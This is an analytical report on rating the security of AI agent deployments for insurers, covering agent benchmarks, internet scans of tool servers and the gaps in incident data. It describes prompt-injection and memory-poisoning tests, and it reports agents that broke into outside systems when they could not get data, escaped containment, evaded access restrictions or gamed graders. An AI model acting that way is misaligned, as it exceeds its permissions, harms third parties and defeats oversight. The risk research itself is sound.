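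The paper rules out using a level "as a prediction of incidents". It describes planned tests of whether agents with higher scores fail less often when tools or networks break, and whether agents that miss the safety requirements break more rules under attack. Good results would make the levels more credible, but the evidence would still come from a laboratory.

### How SkillTester's average can hide a failure

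A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, such as processing returns. It may also contain code that steals data. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, which rates one skill at a time. SkillTester measures usefulness by comparing an agent's work with and without the skill, and security with a separate set of tests called probes.

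The probes come in three groups, which cover abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data. SkillTester calculates the percentage of probes the skill passes in each group and takes the plain average:

security score = (abnormal behaviour + permissions + sensitive data) ÷ 3

A score of 100 is labelled "Pass", a score from 80 to just under 100 is labelled "Caution", and anything lower is labelled "Risky". Suppose the shoe shop is choosing between two skills for handling returns, and each group has ten probes. The results are invented.

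| Skill | Abnormal behaviour | Permissions | Sensitive data | Score | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80.0 | Caution |
| B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 76.7 | Risky |

Skill A mishandles sensitive data in six probes out of ten. It's probably the worse choice for an agent that holds customers' addresses and a payment key, but it gets the better label. If SkillTester reported the lowest of the three results instead of the average, A would get 40 and B would get 70.

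Failures within a group can also count equally even when they differ in severity. A probe in which the skill sends the payment key to a stranger counts the same as one in which it writes a customer's name in a log. One failure lowers the final score by 6.7 points in a group of five probes, but by only 1.7 points in a group of 20.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't reflect severity and measures only how consistently a skill passes the checks. They describe their thresholds as a starting point. The "Pass" label is less vulnerable to averaging, because a skill that fails even one probe can't receive it. For any skill rated below "Pass", a buyer would learn more from the list of failed probes than from the score.

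### AgentCanary: what an agent does under attack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, give agents working tools in a sealed test environment, with inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts made for the purpose, and record every step. They tested twelve models and three agent frameworks, which are the software that connects a model to its tools. The basic set has 496 tasks:

- 181 hide instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page.
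- 110 give the agent a malicious skill.
- 104 start with false or harmful instructions already in the agent's memory.
- 55 have no attacker, only an ambiguous or risky request.
- 46 have the user ask for something harmful directly.

AgentCanary scores separately whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognised the danger and whether it completed the legitimate task. Suppose a delivery note contains a hidden instruction to send the shoe shop's refund to a stranger's card. One agent might try to obey and fail only because the payment system is down. Another might warn the shop about the note but pay the stranger anyway. A third might refuse all refunds, which is safe but useless. A count of successful attacks would rate the first and third agents as equally good, because neither paid the stranger.

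Li and colleagues found that agents with safe outcomes often hadn't recognised the attack. This is a reason to be cautious about safe outcomes, since an agent that avoided harm by luck may not avoid it next time.

AgentCanary's tests start once an attack has reached the agent. In the memory tasks, for example, the attacker has already planted the instructions. The results are therefore evidence of how an agent handles an attack, but a deployment's incident rate also depends on how often it is attacked, which varies between deployments.

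### KYND's website scan and the RiskRubric grades

KYND, which sells cyber risk data to insurers, makes the tool closest to an external security rating, because it looks at organisations from outside. According to Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026), an insurer enters a company's web domain and the tool identifies AI assistants, chatbots and AI features in marketing and shopping software, without asking the company anything. It also identifies which AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) the site allows. Melanie Hayes, KYND's co-founder, argues that until now insurers have had to rely on what companies told them about their AI.

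Beinsure describes an inventory of AI technologies but mentions no score. At the shoe shop, the tool would probably find the chat window, which would give the insurer a reason to ask about refunds. But a scan of the website wouldn't find the €100 limit. A site that allows AI crawlers may not run an agent. The tool launched in September 2026, so there has been little time to compare its results with claims.

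The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, has graded AI models since September 2025. Its RiskRubric combines automated attacks with public information to produce a score out of 100 and a grade from A to F. Its *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) extends the grading to agents and to MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. Version 2 would use several independent assessors and attach a measure of confidence to the results. If the alliance publishes each assessor's results, buyers could see where the assessors disagree.

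### From a product score to the shoe shop

An insurer who looked up the shoe shop's refund agent in each of these systems would learn something different every time.

| Score or tool | What it rates | What the insurer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AIRQ | A product with its default settings | How the supplier ships the agent |
| AgentStripes | One release of an agent's code | Which safeguards the release contains, if its code is available |
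| SkillTester | One add-on skill | How the returns skill behaved in the probes |
| AgentCanary | A model and framework in a test environment | How a similar agent coped with attacks |
| KYND's tool | A company's website | That the shop seems to use a chatbot |

None of the current scores include the shop's own settings, which matter a great deal for customer-service agents. Neelou and colleagues find that the platforms on which companies build such agents are often well defended, but that this protection doesn't extend to the agents built on them. Many of these agents issue refunds through a shared account, with no check on individual payments. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* recommends scoring an agent both as the supplier ships it and as the customer configures it, because the two scores are routinely points apart, a large difference when current scores run only from about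 1 to 8.

Customers can make a product safer, too. Three of the frameworks that Naik and colleagues assessed missed the safety requirements only because a safeguard was off by default. The safeguard was human approval in LangGraph, a limit on steps in Agno, and a sealed environment for running code in OpenAI's agent framework. A company that switches the safeguard on has a safer agent than the published level suggests.

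The sports retailer lets its agent refund any order to any card without approval. Suppose it switches to an agent product that resists manipulation ten times as well as the shoe shop's. All the figures are invented.

| | Shoe shop | Sports retailer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile messages in a year | 200 | 200 |
| Share that fool the model | 10% | 1% |
| Share of those that get past employees | 25% | 100% (no approval) |
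| Incidents | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum loss per incident | €100 | €20,000 |
| Maximum total loss | €500 | €40,000 |

A test of the product measures only the share of messages that fool the model. Its result correctly predicts that the retailer will have fewer incidents, but the retailer could lose 80 times as much money. If the retailer were also better known and received 2,000 hostile messages, it would have 20 incidents, and so both more incidents and larger losses.

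The product score is much more useful to a shop choosing between two products for the same job. If 1 per cent of attack messages succeed against one model and 10 per cent against the other, the shop would have nine-tenths fewer incidents with the first, given the same settings and attackers.

### Why benchmark results may not carry over

Even the share of messages that fool the model is hard to measure. It would have to come from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and the result may not hold in real use, which researchers call a problem of external validity. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* by reading logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did during tests.

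The study's main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which simulated customers ask an airline's agent to change bookings or pay compensation, and the agent has to follow company policy. The study used a strict measure: how often an agent completes a task in all five attempts. An agent that gets a task right 90 per cent of the time would succeed in all five only about 59 per cent of the time.

The logs showed errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and another eight had faults in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average score of the 13 models nearly doubled, from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. A buyer who trusted the original score would have greatly underestimated the agents' reliability, even on the test itself.

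Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, all ones in which the customer keeps pushing for an exception to the policy. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Models with similar overall scores can therefore carry very different risks. The shoe shop would care more about this difference than about the overall score, because customers who learn that persistence works will try it again. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, and the customers were simulated, so the result doesn't show how often either model would give in to real ones.

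A pass-or-fail score also treats all failures alike, so an agent that gives up on a refund gets the same score as one that pays out twice the correct amount. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier tests in which agents made refund errors of that size. They also cite agents that passed tests by finding the answers online or altering the grading code, and cheating of this kind would make a score too high.

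The software around the model also affects results. The airline test used a simple set-up from the benchmark's developers, whereas a shop would use its supplier's software, with different instructions and tools. Kirgis and colleagues report that small changes of this kind, or a different limit on time or computing, can shift results considerably. A shop therefore can't assume that a model will do as well on its website as it did on the benchmark.

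They recommend asking the organisations that deploy agents which failures matter most and searching the logs for those. The shoe shop could replay old conversations through its agent, adding its own refund rules and some persistent customers, and count the improper payments. That would come much closer to rating the deployment, but it requires the shop's logs and settings, which an external rater doesn't have.

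## Whether the causes of agent incidents are visible from outside

Some causes of agent incidents leave traces on the public internet, which an external rater could find without seeing the shoe shop's logs and settings. Researchers have found thousands of agents and tool servers that respond to strangers, and at least one gave out real customer records. But several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 began with agents inside AI companies, where a scanner would probably have found nothing, and the organisations that were broken into weren't running those agents.

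### What shows at each layer

Tool servers are the easiest part of a deployment to find. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting models to outside programs. A program that connects to an MCP server asks for a list of its tools, each with a name and a plain-language description that the model needs to choose between them. A scanner can get the same list unless the server requires a log-in.

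Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan in which the company collected servers' lists of tools but never ran any of the tools. About 90 servers offered tools with names such as "run_command", which suggests that a stranger could run commands on the machine, and 1,056 offered direct access to databases. Nine seemed to handle payments.

If the shoe shop's refund tool were on an open server, a scan might show that the tool exists and takes an order number and an amount, but it wouldn't show the €100 limit. Tool lists can also be misleading. One server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", offered database settings and what looked like keys to 18 other machines, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy or a test.

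A rater can also read public source code without asking the company. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI-assisted search for flaws in more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code. Only 4.1 per cent of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. It estimates that 3.1 to 8.6 per cent of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw. Even a correct finding may not apply to a particular company, which may run an older or altered version of the published code.

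Active testing goes further by sending a server hostile input. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 MCP servers this way in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. One test was a request for a tool to fetch a web address that only the cloud machine itself should be able to reach. A server that normally replied in 0.3 seconds took 11.9, a sign that it had tried to fetch the address. A list of tools doesn't reveal a flaw like that. Bitsight rules out penetration testing, so a rating firm with the same policy would need each owner's permission to test for such flaws.

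Permission and access also determine which systems end up in the results. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in OAuth, a common method of giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. They could fully test 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth. The servers they had to leave out included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well have been some of the better protected. All 119 tested servers had at least one flaw, so a rater could rank them only by how many flaws they had or how serious those were.

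Many of the conditions that make an attack worse are settings that only the owner can see. In Dehghantanha's survey, attacks through cloud services typically depend on access tokens with overly broad permissions, and attacks on an agent's memory depend on write access to it. The table below sorts the layers of a deployment by the kind of access a rater needs. The first evidence column covers what anyone can read, or can learn about a server by querying it, and the second covers simulated attacks that the owner has allowed.

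| Layer | Open to any outsider | Authorised testing | Inside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sometimes the supplier's name | How often hostile messages fool it | Exact version and when it changed |
| Instructions | Usually nothing, unless the code is public | Some rules, from what the agent refuses | The full text |
| Tools | Names and descriptions on open servers | Whether they accept harmful input | Tools on private connections |
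| Permissions | Hints from tool names | Whether one customer can reach another's order | Limits in the payment system or database |
| Credentials | Keys that have leaked in public | Whether weak passwords work | Each key's age, scope and number of users |
| Memory | Almost nothing | Whether planted text changes later actions | What it contains and who can write to it |
| Hosting | Addresses, open ports, software versions | Whether a known flaw is exploitable | Isolation and outgoing connections |
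| Monitoring and approval | Nothing | Whether anyone reacts to a staged attack | Logs, approval records, response times |

Outsiders see most at the hosting layer, which is also what company ratings measure best. They see least of permissions and monitoring.

### How many agents and tool servers scanners have found

In December 2025 Bitsight found roughly 1,000 MCP servers with no authorisation controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Censys counted 12,520 internet-accessible MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that rise may be services that were already online but not yet scanned, because Censys started collecting the data only on 24 April.

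Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers among 28,715 candidate addresses. Of these, 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools, 29 per cent required a fixed key, and the rest used OAuth. Padilla's higher figure, 91.8 per cent, is the share of tested servers that lacked OAuth, which can include servers that keep strangers out with a fixed key. Padilla also left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which removed some of the best-protected ones from the sample. In the one scan for which Padilla gives the number, 106 of 464 servers, or 23 per cent, required no credentials.

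An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open ones, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. A rating that penalised every open server would mostly penalise servers like these.

Wider scans also cover the software around agents. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 per cent in nine months. Almost 114,000 of them ran n8n, a program that links office tools and databases to AI models and stores the credentials for all of them. Censys could read the version number on 89 per cent of these n8n servers, and 76 per cent of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Raters already collect this kind of information about company networks. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't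 prove that a server is vulnerable.

The totals also include systems that no buyer needs rated. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking tools, presumably run by attackers and security testers.

OpenClaw shows how hard it is to get a stable count of exposed agents. It is a free personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, takes orders through chat apps and can read email, edit files and run programs. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026 by searching for the title of the control page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that Bitsight found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February by checking one port every day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found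 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March.

Some of this is real growth, and some comes from counting copies in one study and addresses or days in another. But the share of vulnerable copies differs even between two accounts of SecurityScorecard's research, from 35.4 per cent in its own *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* to 63 per cent in Infosecurity Magazine. Two raters using such data could easily give the same company different grades.

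Deciding who owns an exposed agent is even harder. Amazon's networks host 22.4 per cent of the MCP services that Censys found, and eight networks host about half. When Bitsight matched the copies of OpenClaw it found to organisations, the technology sector had the most. Cruz explains that this sector includes hosting companies, where anyone can rent a server for $5. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem in 2015, when they had to attribute all of Linode, a hosting company, to the city of Mansfield. Bitsight also found some copies in health care, finance and government, where a match may be more likely to identify the actual owner.

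Which servers are reachable also changes quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. Some may have been offline only temporarily, but a rater who scans once a month will miss many deployments and blame companies for others they have already shut down.

### Seven incidents and the scan a month before

#### Agents that attacked someone else

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from a health institute. It found that the server would run commands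 sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password needed. It read some program files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

A scan in May would have found the public portal but probably not the flaw. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, saw OpenAI's warning on 11 September and confirmed the flaw four days later with help from penetration testers. If the agency needed active tests to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had already described, a passive scan would probably not have found it, unless the server reported a software version with a known vulnerability. The damage seems to have been small. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far pointed to no wider compromise of the agency's network.

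A scan of OpenAI would have been even less useful, because scanners find machines that answer requests, and the agent was making them. The agent did leave traces in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses on a user's behalf. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that agents had been using the service to get round access restrictions since at least 6 March, more than three months before the Medicare breach. The records also contain three attempts to break into public data providers, none of which appears to have succeeded. The agents had ordinary research tasks and turned to hacking when they couldn't get the data.

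The warning signs were public, but nobody had recognized them. A rater in May would have seen odd requests from an unknown sender. Cable and colleagues published their findings in September, linking two of the three attempts to OpenAI by comparing their targets, tactics and timing with activity the company had already confirmed.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's weakness was in its internal containment, which no outside scan covers. Hugging Face's weaknesses are less clear. An expert quoted by Scimex describes an agent that found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several systems. An outside scan might have shown the vulnerability, but it probably would not have shown which systems the credentials gave access to.

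The Anthropic incidents have the clearest cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. An external scan can't detect this kind of fault, because it checks whether a company's systems can be reached from the internet, not whether systems inside can connect out.

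The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose volunteers scan the internet for known flaws and warn the owners, differs because the attacker chose to use an agent. According to Beinsure's *DIVD says AI agent carried out cyberattack through software flaw* (2026), the attacker got in through a flaw in a system that DIVD hasn't named, then let an agent choose its next steps inside the network. It was the first successful intrusion at DIVD in almost seven years. Until DIVD names the system, outsiders can't judge whether a scan would have found the flaw.

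#### Agents and tool servers that their owners left open

Three cases involve more ordinary users of agents. One is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, a misconfigured database had exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, including their keys and private messages (*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, 2026). An outsider could observe this cause. But a month earlier there was no Moltbook to scan, and the agents' owners, whose keys were in the database, could have had no security flaws in their own networks.

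In the second case, Zhou and colleagues examined open tool servers and found one that a business had meant to use only internally. It had no log-in, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses. A scanner would have found the server if it was already online a month before, but would have needed to check the tool list or run a query to recognise it as more serious than the test servers around it.

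The third case, the exposed OpenClaw copies, is easy to see from outside. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 of them to earlier breach activity. A scan a month earlier would have missed nearly all the exposed copies, since Bitsight had seen fewer than 1,000 between the start of January and the 27th.

| Incident | Who ran the agent or server | Who suffered | Cause visible at the operator a month before? | Weakness visible at the victim a month before? |
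|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Services Australia | No | Probably only by active testing |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Owners of the outside systems | No | Unclear |
| DIVD, September 2026 | Unknown attacker | DIVD | No | Unknown |
| Moltbook database, January 2026 | Moltbook | Owners of the agents | Not yet online | No, the fault was Moltbook's |
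| Open customer-records server | Unnamed business | That business and its customers | Yes, if already online | Same server |
| OpenClaw copies, early 2026 | Individuals and companies | Mostly the owners | Yes, but few were online yet | Same machine |

The cases in this table were handpicked, so the percentage with externally visible causes would not be a reliable estimate for agent incidents in general. How each case became public is also closely related to how it was coded. Researchers who look for open systems found the customer-records server and the OpenClaw copies, so the causes of those cases were bound to be visible from outside. When a company's agent deletes the wrong files because its permissions were too broad, the public usually hears of it only if someone inside talks. Other cases made the news because a famous AI company was involved.

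The two middle columns matter more than the count. In the first four cases the victim wasn't running the agent, so a rating of the victim's own agents would have been irrelevant, though an ordinary company security rating might have been some use. Sabin (2026) observes in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents don't need new ways to break in, because they can use the existing ones faster. If so, the old measurements of patching and open ports may help predict who will be attacked by an agent, but they are much less useful for predicting whose agent will carry out the attack.

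### What embedded evaluators would inspect

The checks that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes for AI developers closely match the faults behind the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. On monitoring, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether the monitors cover the activity that could do serious harm, whether they reliably flag it and whether anyone reviews the flags. On permissions, evaluators would check whether agents can get round the restrictions. On alignment, they would look for models that deceive people or game their tests, and ask whether the methods that keep a model in check will still work on more capable ones.

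Evaluators would need to examine the monitoring systems, test environments and internal models directly, interview staff, and read agent logs and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues want the company to give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

An evaluator with this access could have checked whether Anthropic's test environment had a route to the internet. Inside evidence is of little use, though, until someone looks at the right part of it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the records of what its agent did, but its security team documented the breach only by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of agent runs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes a related problem, which is that the tools for working out why an agent misbehaved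 had a gap at the time of its tests.

### Does visible carelessness reveal hidden carelessness?

Defenders of outside ratings could reasonably reply that visible neglect can be a sign of hidden neglect, as they already argue about expired certificates. A company that leaves agent servers open to strangers may also give its agents too much access and never read their logs.

OpenClaw provides some support, because exposing it takes effort, as Cruz describes. The owner first has to make the program accept connections from other machines. An error then blocks the control page until the owner either sets up a relay that makes outside visitors look local or turns on a setting called "allowInsecureAuth". The program still requires a password or token, but it accepts one as weak as "a". An owner who does all this has overridden a safeguard and ignored the warnings, and I wouldn't expect that person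 to be strict about what the agent may do.

That inference is about one person and one machine, and it weakens as a rater extends it to a whole company. It also works in only one direction, because a well-configured OpenClaw can't be seen from the internet. A company with ten carefully run agents looks the same as a company with ten carelessly run ones behind a firewall, or with none.

The strength of the argument depends on how closely visible habits correlate with hidden ones. In a hypothetical example, agents with loose permissions have an incident in 3 per cent of years and agents with tight permissions in 1 per cent. A rater can't see the permissions and sorts companies only by whether their networks look well maintained.

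| Untidy companies with loose permissions | Tidy companies with loose permissions | Incident rate, untidy | Incident rate, tidy | Relative risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.3 |

If there is no link between the two habits, the rating does not predict incidents. With a modest link, the rating barely separates the groups, even though permissions triple the risk. The rating preserves most of the difference in risk only if the link is very strong.

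The link would be strong only if several conditions held. The same people, or at least the same managers, would have to look after both the network and the agents. SecurityScorecard itself warns that employees experiment with OpenClaw and that suppliers adopt such tools without formal review. In those cases, an exposed copy reflects one employee's behavior more than the security team's. The rater would also have to match each exposed server to the right company, which is difficult because cloud providers host so many of them. Companies would have to differ in how they set up their agents. If most buy the same few products and keep the default settings, careful and careless companies will give their agents much the same permissions. Finally, the visible signs would have to reflect how careful a company is, not just how many agents it runs.

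The closest thing to data on this question comes from SecurityScorecard, which linked 549 exposed copies of OpenClaw, about 1.4 per cent of those it found, to earlier breach activity. This fits the idea that some companies are careless about security in general, but it is weak evidence. The breach activity came before the exposure, so the figure doesn't show whether exposure predicts later breaches. We also can't tell whether 1.4 per cent is high without a figure for similar addresses that had no OpenClaw. Some of the breach activity may date from previous users of cheap rented servers.

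An insurer could test the central premise without waiting for incidents. It would ask a few hundred clients of similar size for their agents' permission settings and approval rules, have a rating firm scan the same clients, and check whether those with poorly maintained networks also set looser limits on their agents.

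## Whether there is enough incident data to test an agent rating

Testing whether an agent rating predicts incidents requires scoring deployments and then tracking which ones have incidents. If deployments with low grades have three times the risk, about 35 incidents would probably be enough to detect the difference. Researchers have already catalogued more agent incidents than that, but their catalogues leave out deployments that had no incidents, which the test also needs.

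### What each source counts

| Source | What it counts | What it mostly misses | Does it include parties without an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Events that reached the press, a court or a researcher's website | Quiet losses inside companies | No |
| Developers' disclosures | Misbehaviour that a developer found and chose to publish | Most of what happens at its customers | No |
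| Mandatory reports | Harm above a legal threshold | Small losses and near misses | No |
| Insurance claims | Losses that a policy covers | Uninsured losses, and often the agent's role | Yes |
| Surveys | Whatever respondents think an incident is | Incidents that nobody noticed | Yes |

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful public database for agents, which was built from 17 kinds of source. After duplicates were merged, it held 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. Only 184 involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. Harm occurred in just five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and flaws reported to suppliers, but in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The overall share of records involving harm, 38 per cent, therefore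 depends mainly on how much researchers publish.

Data like these could easily make a rating look more predictive than it is. In the 336 records where a generative AI agent itself acted, harm occurred in 8 per cent of the cases involving simple assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems, so a rating that marked down autonomous agents would appear to predict harm. But more than nine in ten of the assistant records came from researchers, whose work rarely harms anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that every group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems.

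The registry is even less help with permissions, because it lacks the level of tool access for all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources also don't show how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates, rank suppliers or score the risk of deployments.

General AI incident databases need more work before anyone can use them to test an agent rating. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched two of them for the names of agent products and for the words "agent" and "bot". The search returned 979 records, and each had to be checked for a real agent and an actual failure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on three collections of news reports that don't share a definition of an incident.

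Double counting is another problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that turns news stories into entries with AI-written summaries. Two of its entries, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (28 July 2026) and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (31 July), cover the same incident. According to the first, the agent broke into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, but left the company's core platform intact. The second lists Modal itself among the breached companies. A rater who used both entries could count one incident twice and misidentify the victim.

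### How a lost refund disappears from the record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how incidents reach a public database as a funnel. People have to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and then someone has to report it. Each stage favours dramatic, English-language cases with vocal victims, and the biases compound from one stage to the next.

Suppose the shoe shop's agent overpays some refunds. As an invented example, say there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone notices, a 50 per cent chance that they then blame the agent, a 10 per cent chance that the shop then tells an outsider and a 10 per cent chance that a journalist then writes about it. One in 400 such losses would reach a news-based database. If a famous AI company's agent had a 90 per cent chance at each stage, about two in three of its failures would reach the database.

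Even aviation, which has a much older reporting system, has incomplete incident data. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. It also cites research showing that voluntary reports at American airlines tended to follow accidents. Reports can therefore increase because people have become more alert, even if the danger hasn't changed.

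Something similar may have happened with AI developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a public page of misbehaviour by its agents, which listed 19 cases by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four cases added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. A researcher who stopped counting at the end of July would have missed those three.

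The nineteen are also reports, and one report can cover many events. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that in one of the first six, a model in training left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints 27 times. The behaviour is worrying, but it wasn't a loss at a customer's deployment. The disclosures are also voluntary. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* covers a case in which agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed it because it resembled cases already published. Fortune (2026) reports that the outside researchers who exposed it soon found more affected websites.

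Relying on disclosures would punish the companies that disclose most. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts partly reflect how much each company published, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents are seven times as dangerous. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, selected as the most interesting of a larger number. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

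### What the law and the insurers record

Mandatory reporting removes some of that choice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the European Union's code for developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the authorities, not the public. An incident in which agents fill a disused wiki with messages doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

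The deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so it doesn't limit the time before anyone notices. In the Medicare case, Beinsure's *OpenAI Medicare incident in Australia exposes AI agent disclosure risks* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance estimate that OpenAI took about 84 days to warn the Australian agency. Only about 30 of those days came after OpenAI discovered the incident, and a rule of this kind could have shortened only that period.

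The EU's AI Act also requires reports of severe incidents in high-risk deployments, as Trout and colleagues note, though a shoe shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Older laws require many companies to disclose data breaches, but these laws weren't written with agents in mind, so a report may leave out an agent's part in the breach.

Annual reports don't supply the missing incident data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in their filings to the US securities regulator. When a filing doesn't cover an incident, the researchers can't tell whether the incident cost nothing or the company withheld the cost. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent.

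Insurance claims are more promising because an insurer also knows which clients didn't claim, but the records for agents aren't ready to use. Trout and colleagues estimate that most agent risk falls under existing policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, so an insurer may record a loss as an ordinary cyber attack or professional error. Many disputes end in private settlements months or years after the event. Some failures never become claims because a faulty agent can keep producing plausible wrong answers without crashing.

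Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data and record the model, the cause and the estimated loss for each incident. Insurers have tended to keep such data to themselves, hoping to set better prices than their rivals. A smaller step would be for each insurer to ask on its forms how many agents a client runs and whether one was involved in the loss. Within a few years, the insurer would have the data on both agent use and agent-related losses that a test needs.

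### RSA's survey of 2,551 leaders

Surveys already cover companies with and without incidents. RSA commissioned an online survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders in September and October 2026. The respondents worked in nine countries, at organisations with at least 2,500 employees, and didn't know who the sponsor was. Hinton reports that 40.7 per cent said an AI agent had led to a security incident at their organisation. The figure was 49 per cent among leaders who were extremely confident they could find every agent they had, and 17 per cent among the least confident.

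RSA offers two explanations. Companies that had an incident may have invested in controls afterwards and now feel more confident, or companies may be more confident than their controls justify. A third explanation would be a bigger problem for testing ratings. A company that can find all its agents is more likely to notice when one causes trouble, so a company that has lost track of its agents may have had the same incident without knowing it.

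Better detection could completely hide a rating's ability to predict incidents. Suppose a rater gives 1,000 deployments a high grade and 1,000 a low one, and the low-graded ones actually have three times as many incidents.

| Grade | True incidents | Share that the company notices | Recorded incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Low | 30 | 30% | 9 |

The rating is right, but the recorded relative risk is 1. If the low-graded companies noticed only 20 per cent of their incidents, they would appear safer than the high-graded ones.

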